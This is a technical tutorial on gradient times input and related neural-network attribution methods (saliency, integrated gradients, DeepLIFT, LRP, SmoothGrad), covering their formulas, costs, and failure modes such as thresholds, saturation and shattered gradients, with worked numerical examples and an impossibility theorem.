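# Gradient times input and other cheap attribution methods: when local gradients mislead

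## What gradient times input computes and what it is compared with

Gradient times input explains a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel of a photograph, a letter of a DNA sequence, a column of a table) contributed to the output. Researchers call any method that produces such scores an attribution method. Gradient times input is among the least computationally demanding, since it needs only one gradient, and every deep learning library already computes gradients to train networks.

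Here f(x) is the output under study, and x₁, …, xₙ are the features. In a classifier, f is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. If it equals 2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives and describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in this particular input.

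### Three formulas

The use of the gradient as an explanation predates the boom in deep learning. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a classified data point as the local gradient of the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the idea to large image classifiers. They began with a linear score, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters, and then approximated the network near a given image by a linear function. The weights of that local approximation are the gradient, so their saliency map is

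saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

and in a colour image the largest of the three channel values stands for the pixel. A bright pixel is one that needs little change to move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they had some success in using the maps to locate objects: a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, from a network that had never seen a bounding box, against 29.9% for the winner. They differentiated the raw class score. For a companion technique in the same paper they explained the preference: a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

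Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign, and whether that matters depends on the data. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. For such images, the researchers found that the absolute value gave clearer maps.

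Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that saliency maps improve substantially if one multiplies the gradient by the input:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The justification is again a first-order Taylor expansion, this time used to estimate the output at an all-zero input. It gives f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and therefore Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ f(x) − f(0). Each term of the sum is then one feature's share of the difference. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that this step omits the remainder of the expansion. The remainder is reliably small only close to x, and zero may not be close to x.

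A year later Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the single gradient with an average. One chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image. Then one collects gradients all along the straight line from x′ to x:

integrated gradientsᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Integrated gradients were designed to address saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient at x is near zero even for features that matter. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Every path method, which accumulates gradients along some route from baseline to input, has this property, though different routes divide the total differently. Economists had faced the same problem when dividing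 the cost of a joint project among its participants, and integrated gradients match a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

### A linear example and two questions

The function f(a, b) = 2a − 3b + 1 has gradient (2, −3) everywhere. At a = 3, b = 1, its output is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and gradient times input gives 3 · 2 = 6 for a and 1 · (−3) = −3 for b. The two scores sum to 3, which equals f(3, 1) − f(0, 0) = 4 − 1. The constant 1 belongs to neither feature and cancels in the difference. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives (6, −3), because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

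Saliency gives (2, 3), which ranks b above a, while gradient times input ranks a above b. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. Saliency measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Increasing b by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while the same increase in a raises it by only 0.2. Gradient times input measures how much each feature contributed to the difference from the baseline. Here a added 6 and b subtracted 3. Koenen and Wright make the same distinction for linear models in general: a coefficient describes a variable's effect, whatever its value in a given case, and the coefficient times the value describes what the variable contributed in that case.

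The second question has no answer until someone chooses a baseline. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where f = 0, changes the integrated gradients to (4, 0) for the same model and input. The score for b is now 0 because b has the same value at the baseline and the input.

Gradient times input estimates a feature's share of the output, but the only information it uses about the model is the slope at x. For a linear function the estimate is exact, because the slope is the same all the way from zero to x. In a network the slope can change along the way, and then the product may be far from the feature's actual share. Whether it is far off in practice, and on which kinds of task, is an empirical question.

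### What multiplying by the input changes

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a sensitivity into a contribution, because the product reflects the feature's strength and sign as well as the slope. The method also implicitly measures everything against a baseline input of zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They count the plain gradient's lack of a baseline as a limitation, since the gradient describes the output only at one point.

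A feature whose value is zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball's pixels can never appear on the map, however strongly the network relies on them. Integrated gradients multiply by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so any feature that equals its baseline value scores zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that with an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients fail to highlight the body of a dark object. This is correct as a comparison with a black image, since black pixels account for none of the difference, but a user who asks why the network saw a ball wants a comparison with a different baseline.

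In tabular data, zero often has a meaning of its own, which causes problems. If a model's output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, gradient times input gives temperature a score of 10 on a 10 °C day. If the same model is rewritten to take Fahrenheit, the slope becomes 0.56, the value becomes 50 and the score becomes about 28, though every prediction is unchanged. Koenen and Wright list gradient times input and integrated gradients among several methods whose scores can change when a constant is added to the inputs.

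Multiplying by the input also affects how a map looks. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the input as a model-independent filter that may reduce noise. Smilkov and colleagues agree that the product looks sharper but question the source of the sharpness, because a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A sharp map is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

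### One-hot inputs

Models of DNA usually read sequences in one-hot encoding, which gives each position four slots, for A, C, G and T, and puts a 1 in the slot of the letter present and 0 in the other three. The gradient of the model's output with respect to a sequence of length L is then a 4 × L table. Multiplying it by the input sets three of the four derivatives at each position to zero and leaves the derivative for the letter present unchanged. If the derivatives at a position are 0.2 for A, −0.1 for C, 0.7 for G and 0.4 for T, and the sequence has a G there, the position scores 0.7.

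The implicit baseline is a position with no letter, which no real sequence contains, so the scores can include an arbitrary offset. Exactly one slot per position is 1, so adding 5 to all four weights of a linear model at the G's position and subtracting 5 from its constant term doesn't change its output on any valid sequence, but it raises the G's score from 0.7 to 5.7. Shrikumar and colleagues noted this problem in their 2016 paper and advised subtracting the mean of the four weights in the first layer. The mean derivative here is 0.3, so the G would score 0.4 with or without the added 5. Using a baseline with a quarter of each letter and summing over the four slots also gives 0.4. In the 2017 paper, they compared DNA with the expected background frequencies of the letters, or with several shuffled copies of the sequence, and averaged the results.

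### The neighbouring methods

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. It passes these differences back from the output to the features, using ratios of finite changes instead of the derivatives used in ordinary backpropagation. The scores sum to the difference in output, and a feature can receive credit even where its gradient is zero.

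*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards, one layer at a time, so that the shares in every layer add up to the score. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this rule layer-wise conservation. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the simplest redistribution rule is equivalent to gradient times input in a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, provided that the bias terms take part in the redistribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) then proved when four such methods agree or approximate one another.

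SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues devised it after they saw the derivatives for a single pixel change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Judging the maps by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well. The result is still a sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood of the input, unless one also multiplies it by the input.

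*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel forms a small map of where some pattern occurs. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. This gives a coarse picture of the regions that favour the class. Like gradient times input, Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by values, but the values are internal activations. Researchers who study language models use a similar product, attribution patching, to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another.

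### Cost in model passes

A forward pass runs the network once on one input. A single backward pass then carries derivatives from the output to the input and yields the gradient for every feature, however many there are. For DNA, the obvious alternative is in silico mutagenesis, which means changing each letter in turn, rerunning the model and recording the change in the output. Each letter has three possible replacements, so a sequence of length L takes 3L forward passes, plus one for the original.

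| Method | Passes for one input |
|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward (input and baseline), 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 forward and 50 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and as many backward |
| In silico mutagenesis | 3L forward |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that the range for integrated gradients was sufficient to bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model that they describe as highly nonlinear. Because of completeness, the user can check whether the scores add up to the difference in output, and add steps if they do not. The scores from gradient times input can likewise be compared with f(x) − f(0), but there are no steps to add if they do not match. For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, and Koenen and Wright's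 software uses 50 as the default for both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

These differences in compute matter little for a single photograph, but they matter for 10,000 DNA sequences of 200 letters, the length Shrikumar and colleagues used in their 2016 simulation. For that many sequences, gradient times input takes 10,000 backward passes, integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 500,000, and mutagenesis takes 6 million forward passes.

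## Theory: where one gradient is enough and where it fails

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, taken at the input. The single step gives the exact integrated gradients value whenever the gradient is constant along the straight line from the baseline to the input. This is true of linear functions and of some networks that are far from linear.

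### Networks without bias terms

A layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias to each sum, and passes the results through an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose every bias is zero. Doubling the input then doubles every sum in the first layer. ReLU keeps the negative sums at zero and passes on the doubled positive ones, so the next layer's sums double too, and so on up to the output. The same holds for any positive factor t:

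f(tx) = t · f(x)

Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives t · ∂f/∂xᵢ(tx) = t · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x), and dividing by t leaves

∂f/∂xᵢ(tx) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

If a model satisfies f(tx) = t · f(x) for t ≥ 0, its gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to x, excluding zero itself. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline average the gradient along this line, so the score for feature i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Differentiating f(tx) = t · f(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). Since f(0) = 0, the scores are complete, meaning they sum to f(x) − f(0).

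The function f(a, b) = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is a small example. At (3, 1) only the first unit is active, the output is 5, the gradient is (2, −1), and the scores are 6 and −1. At (1, 3) only the second unit is active, the output is 2, the gradient is (−1, 1), and the scores are −1 and 3. The gradients at the two points differ, so the function is not linear. The argument still holds because scaling either point towards zero never switches a unit on or off.

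Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and extended it to functions where f(tx) = tᵏ · f(x) and k is at least 1. For these functions, integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by k. For example, the product ab has k = 2 and outputs 6 at (3, 2). Gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, while integrated gradients give 3 to each. Gradient times input overstates the total but ranks the features correctly.

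Leaky ReLU, average pooling, max pooling, convolutions and skip connections preserve homogeneity, but sigmoid and tanh units do not. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases and measured the average relative gap between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap between methods, with biases | Gap between methods, without |
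|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small gaps in the last column come from approximating the integral with a finite sum. The large gaps show that the two methods give very different scores on ordinary image classifiers, but not which scores are better. The theorem also doesn't help someone who already has a network with biases, because the bias-free versions are separately trained networks.

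Hesse and colleagues wanted attribution scores that were quick to compute during training, where penalizing them can discourage a network from relying on unwanted features. The competing method, which samples baselines at random, needed about 32 samples to match theirs. Using that many samples made training ResNet-50 on one GPU roughly 130 times slower.

A bias-free network can't respond to absolute levels. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every logit by 0.3 and leaves the predicted class unchanged. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast of ImageNet images in this way, the bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost much of it. This is an advantage for photographs, but it would be a serious defect in a model that should raise an alarm when a patient's temperature passes 38 °C, since a homogeneous function of temperature alone can't have a threshold at 38.

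### When LRP and DeepLIFT give the same scores

To compute a derivative, backpropagation multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each route from a feature to the output, then sums over all routes. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP and DeepLIFT compute the same sum with a different factor in place of the slope. Their proof covers the ε-rule of LRP, which adds a small constant to each denominator for stability, and the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT. Here φ is the activation function, z is the sum entering the unit, and z̄ is that sum when the network receives the baseline.

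| Method | Factor at each activation function |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) |
| LRP | φ(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) |

For ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. This explains why, as Shrikumar and colleagues had shown, LRP with biases included in its denominators is equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved the equivalence layer by layer, for max pooling as well as ReLU, in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They represent each bias as an extra input neuron with a constant activation of 1. These neurons receive a share of the output, so the scores of the real features need not add up to the whole output.

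DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches LRP if the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, because z̄ is then zero everywhere and the two methods use the same factor. In a bias-free ReLU network, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT therefore all give the same scores. In a bias-free tanh network, LRP and DeepLIFT still agree, but gradient times input differs. At z = 3, LRP and DeepLIFT use a factor of 0.33, while gradient times input uses the slope, which is 0.01. LRP fails with sigmoid units because a sigmoid outputs about 0.5 near z = 0, so the factor φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrates its scores on a few features and is no longer meaningful.

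Sarpong and Commey write in their survey that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions, and that it stops being equivalent to LRP once a network has biases. The proofs by Hesse and colleagues and by Ancona and colleagues show that both conditions are too strict. A study that finds agreement between this form of LRP and gradient times input on a ReLU network has run the same method twice, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

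Even an exact decomposition of the function can mislead readers about the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, a second sensor records only the noise, and a model recovers the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. With a signal of 2 and noise of 5, the readings are 7 and 5, and all four methods give scores of 7 and −5. The second sensor gets a large score although it records none of the signal. The score correctly describes what the model computes, but a biologist or neuroscientist who reads it as evidence of where the signal lies will wrongly conclude that the second sensor picks it up.

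Kindermans and colleagues made this argument for linear models and then added noise to images of handwritten digits. Gradient times input produced crisp maps on the clean digits, partly because the background pixels were zero, but the maps deteriorated as the noise grew. The plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

### What a bias term does

A simple function with a threshold is f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11 the output and slope are both 1, so gradient times input gives 11. Between 0 and 11, the slope is 0 for the first ten elevenths of the interval and 1 for the last eleventh, so the average slope is 1/11. Integrated gradients multiply the input by this average, which gives 11 · 1/11 = 1, the actual change in the output.

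The score also jumps near x = 10. At x = 9.99 the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives 0. At x = 10.01 the score is 10.01, though the output has risen by only 0.01. Integrated gradients give 0 and 0.01 at these two points.

The missing amount has a simple formula. Close to any particular input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + B(x)

B(x) collects the effects of all the biases in the units that are active at x. In the example it is −10, and 11 − 10 = 1. Gradient times input leaves out B(x). When x passes 10, the sum jumps up by 10 and B(x) jumps down by 10, so the output does not jump. FullGrad, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, adds the bias contributions back, so its total equals f(x) exactly. It attributes 11 to the feature and −10 to the bias. This is a defensible account of the arithmetic inside the unit, because x did supply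 11 and the threshold subtracted 10. Integrated gradients instead subtract the threshold from the feature's attribution.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients rank features in the same order when the features feed one unit with one threshold. For ReLU(a + b − 10) at (8, 3), gradient times input gives 8 and 3, while integrated gradients give 0.73 and 0.27, the same ratio. The order can change when features face different thresholds. For ReLU(a − 9) + ReLU(b) at (10, 5), gradient times input gives (10, 5) and integrated gradients give (1, 5). Gradient times input ranks a above b, although a contributes only 1 of the output of 6.

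### Saturation

With a threshold the slope arrives late on the line. With saturation it arrives early and has gone by the time the input is reached. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) as their example. At x = 1 the output has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero, but the slope is only 0.034, so gradient times input also gives 0.034. Integrated gradients recover the full 0.993. The error grows with the strength of the feature:

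| x | Output, and integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

When the evidence is weak, the single-gradient score is a fair estimate. The score peaks at x = 0.2 and then falls as the evidence grows, even though the output keeps rising. Someone comparing scores across inputs could therefore conclude that the feature matters least for the inputs where it raises the output most.

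Sundararajan and colleagues based one of their axioms, sensitivity, on the extreme case. It requires a non-zero score whenever the input and baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs. A single gradient violates the axiom because their example function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues gave an example in which a feature switches a unit off. With both inputs at the baseline of 0, a hidden ReLU has an activation of 2 and the network outputs 0.5. With both inputs at −1, the ReLU is inactive and the output is 0.1. Both gradients are then zero even though the inputs lowered the output, whereas DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of −0.13 and −0.27. Shrikumar and colleagues also pointed to the gates in recurrent networks, whose sigmoid and tanh functions are nearly flat at high and low inputs.

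A bias-free ReLU network cannot saturate in this way, because f(tx) = t · f(x), which keeps growing along the line from zero when f(x) is positive. In ReLU networks, both thresholds and saturation along this line depend on the biases.

Gradient times input can miss redundant features. The function f(a, b) = min(1, a + b) is like an alarm that either of two smoke detectors can set off. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0), so gradient times input gives zero to both features. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each partial derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so integrated gradients give 0.5 to each feature.

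The zeros correctly describe the effect of removing either feature alone. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and setting b to 0 does the same. Only removing both lowers the output to 0, and integrated gradients divide that joint effect between the two features. Ancona and colleagues show that removing a single feature also amounts to averaging a gradient along a line, but along this line only that feature changes and the others keep their values. In the example, b stays at 1 as a falls to 0, so the slope with respect to a is zero all the way.

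No pair of scores can match all these removals, because the single removals require both scores to be 0 and the joint removal requires them to add up to 1. So if a method is tested by removing one feature at a time, the gradient will do well on redundant features, and integrated gradients will appear to overrate them. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can match the removal of every subset of features unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Bilodeau and colleagues have since published a broader impossibility theorem.

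If the output of a network with many inputs no longer changes as x moves along the line from zero, then Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0. Individual derivatives can still be large, because positive and negative terms may cancel in that sum. A map of gradient times input can then show many strong scores that sum to zero.

Integrated gradients also include gradients from such flat stretches. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) show an ImageNet photograph for which the logit climbs to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. They judged gradients from the steep part of a path to be informative and those from the flat part to be noisy, and proposed weighting each gradient by how fast the logit is changing at that point.

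### Shattered gradients

A single gradient can also fail because it changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues named this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). Sarpong and Commey describe it as a stronger failure than saturation. They write that in deep networks the gradients at different inputs become nearly independent and resemble white noise, and that the effect grows with depth.

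Small ripples in the output are enough to make gradient times input misleading. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, so it is practically a straight line with slope 1, but its derivative, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Gradient times input gives 6.6 at x = 1 and −8.9 at x = 1.002. Integrated gradients give 1.01 and 1.00, because the ripples cancel along the path.

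Depth makes it easy for a network's output to oscillate. Two ReLU units can make the output rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Repeating this in ten successive layers creates 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of +1,024 and −1,024, while the output stays between 0 and 1. This pattern requires deliberately chosen weights, and a trained network may not come close to it. But it shows that even with a modest number of units, the gradient at one point can be almost useless for predicting the output at nearby points.

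The averaging in SmoothGrad is a direct remedy. Let f̃(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε. Under mild conditions, averaging and differentiating can change places:

∇f̃(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε)

The averaged gradient is therefore the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. In the rippled example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 reduces the amplitude of the derivative's oscillation from 10 to about 0.11, so the averaged slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

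The average has to use signed gradients. If one takes absolute values first, the rippled function gets an average slope of about 6.4. As Sarpong and Commey note, this version is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

More noise gives steadier scores, but they reflect the model's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood and are less specific to the input. Modest noise also doesn't fix saturation. For min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features leaves a + b close to 2, far from the bend at 1, so the averaged gradient is still zero.

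### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey's survey, which draws on 105 works, traces most disagreements among methods to five choices:

- the value function, which defines the prediction when only some of the features are present;
- the baseline;
- the path from the baseline to the input;
- the distribution of perturbed inputs that count as nearby;
- the conservation rule, for methods such as LRP that pass a fixed quantity back through the network.

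The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the relevant choices, and that otherwise it reflects the choices. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies state these choices.

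Comparing gradient times input with zero-baseline integrated gradients is unusually informative because the two methods differ only in how many points they sample on the straight line from zero to the input. A gap between their results is a sign that the output's slope changes along that line, whether because of a threshold, saturation or ripples. Users can't tell which of these is responsible from the gap alone, but they usually can by plotting the output along the line.

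### Logit or probability

Before any of the five choices, someone has to decide which output to explain. In a classifier with two classes, the network turns a logit z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

Taking the gradient of the probability p instead of the logit z multiplies every feature's score by p(1 − p). The ranking for one input stays the same, but the size of the scores changes with z. The factor is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.000045 at z = 10, more than 5,000 times smaller. The most confident predictions therefore get the smallest scores, so comparing or averaging scores across inputs is misleading. This is another case of saturation, which the user introduced by choosing the probability. The guarantee for bias-free networks is also lost, because their logits are homogeneous but their probabilities level off at 1. The softmax inside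 a language model's attention layers can saturate in a similar way.

Methods that satisfy completeness avoid the vanishing slope, but the total they divide among the inputs is still limited. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a probability with logit a + b. The probability can rise only from 0.5 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives a score of 0.5 to a when a = 100 and b = 0, but 0.25 to each input when both are 100. Applied to the logit, DeepLIFT gives a score of 100 to a in both cases.

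With more than two logits, or two separate ones, the choice can even reverse a sign. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, and for class c

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

The probability of a class rises only if its logit rises faster than the average rate across all logits, weighted by the class probabilities. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "cat" at a rate of 2 and the logit of "dog" at a rate of 3, and both classes have a probability of 0.5. The feature looks like evidence for "cat" because the cat logit has a gradient of 2. But the gradient of the cat probability is 0.5 · (2 − 2.5) = −0.25, so increasing the feature makes the network less likely to answer "cat".

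As a compromise, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit after subtracting the average weight across classes in the last layer, which doesn't alter the softmax probabilities. The feature then scores −0.5 per unit for "cat", and a feature that raises all the logits equally scores zero. When the question is why the network preferred one class to another, explaining the difference between their logits has the same effect. Unlike a probability, that difference doesn't flatten as the network becomes more confident.

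## Theory: why averaging gradients along a path can do worse

Integrated gradients handle thresholds and saturation because they average the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. That average can also hide what the model does at the input, even with a single feature. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then fall linearly to 1 at x = 1. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1.

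At x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −2, so gradient times input gives 1 for f and −2 for g. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give 1 for both. For g, the slope is 2 over the first three quarters of the line and −2 over the last quarter, and 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · (−2) = 1. By completeness, the score for a single feature must equal g(1) − g(0), regardless of how g behaves in between.

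Suppose a user wants to know what happens if x drops from 1 to 0.9. The output of f falls to 0.9 and the output of g rises to 1.2. The gradient predicts both changes correctly, but integrated gradients give f and g the same score even though their outputs move in opposite directions. If the user instead asks how much higher the output is at 1 than at 0, integrated gradients give the correct answer for both functions, and gradient times input is badly wrong for g.

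### The impossibility theorem

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, the way the method divides that sum need not carry information about the model's behaviour near the input. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that scores a feature by the average change in the output when the feature joins a random set of the others.

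Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model near x, such as whether raising feature i slightly would raise the output. The user sees only the scores and answers by applying a rule to them, such as "yes if the score is positive". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Sensitivity and specificity sum to 1 for any such guessing, so a useful rule must have a sum greater than 1.

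The theorem needs two assumptions:

- the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about (for methods that use many baselines, some of them do);
- the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near x and bend freely elsewhere.

Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption, since ReLU networks can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a sum above 1 for every model in the class.

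The proof, like the example with g, relies on being able to choose the function's behaviour near the input and the attribution score independently. Suppose a function starts at 6 when x = 0, falls to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and then rises with a slope of 1 through x = 1. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 − 6 = −5, although raising x slightly from 1 raises the output. Starting the function at 0 instead of 6 changes the score to 1, and starting it at 100 changes the score to −99. Neither change affects the function between 0.9 and 1.1.

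The construction extends to many features by linearity. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score of its own function, and each function can bend separately between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Two models can therefore have identical lists of scores even though the answer to the user's question is yes for one and no for the other. If the rule outputs yes with probability q on that list, it is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the second, which is no better than guessing.

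The theorem depends on both assumptions. If the baseline for g moves from 0 to 0.9, integrated gradients give 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which has the correct sign, but the method then measures only a small change near the input. The bias-free ReLU networks discussed earlier are not rich enough for the theorem because their output is linear along the line from zero to the input, so such a network with one feature could never behave like g.

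### Worst cases, trained networks and direct queries

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models and doesn't show how often trained networks come close to it. Integrated gradients fails on one network for molecules, but researchers built that network deliberately to make it fail. Under the conditions of another proposition by Bilodeau and colleagues, the sign inferred for a feature is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

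They also ran hypothesis tests on eight datasets and plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how many more true positives a rule gains as it allows more false positives. Random guessing follows the diagonal. They conclude that once a user has defined the question precisely, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

For g, a single evaluation at x = 0.9 shows whether lowering x to 0.9 raises the output. With many features, the user has to sample more points in the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a bound on how many evaluations are enough for a reliable answer, which is about 20,000 for ten features. That is practical for a small model of tabular data, but it is far more than the 20 to 300 gradients that integrated gradients usually requires. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so a user would probably have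 to narrow the question to a few regions first.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient itself is reliable only for very small changes to the input. At x = 1 the slope of g is −2, so a linear prediction for x = 0.4 is 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.2. The real output falls from 1 to 0.8, so the gradient gets even the direction wrong. A rich class of models also contains functions that reverse direction much closer to the input than g does, so for any fixed size of change, the gradient can mislead for some function in the class.

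The result also applies only to questions about the model near x. A lender who asks why an applicant scored 40 points below the average applicant wants the difference from a distant baseline divided among the features, so completeness is a sensible requirement. An applicant who asks which change would raise the score next month is asking a local question, and an attribution that satisfies completeness can point in the wrong direction.

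### The case for integrated gradients from axioms

The main theoretical argument for integrated gradients starts from properties that any attribution should have. In Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post about attributing activations in one layer of a network to activations in an earlier one, researchers at this AI safety organisation propose five requirements:

- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
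- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the quantity being explained.
- **Sensitivity:** a feature on which the output does not depend scores zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the scores.
- **Consistency under coordinate transformations:** if one rotates the axes so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis gets the whole score.

Their "sensitivity" requires that irrelevant features get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier argued against the plain gradient with a different axiom of the same name, which requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the output on its own.

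According to the post, the economist Friedman showed in 2004 that only path methods and weighted averages of them meet the first four requirements. These methods can still give different scores. For the product ab at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), raising a first and then b gives a score of 0 to a and 1 to b, because raising a has no effect while b is still 0. Raising b first gives 1 to a and 0 to b, and the straight line gives 0.5 to each.

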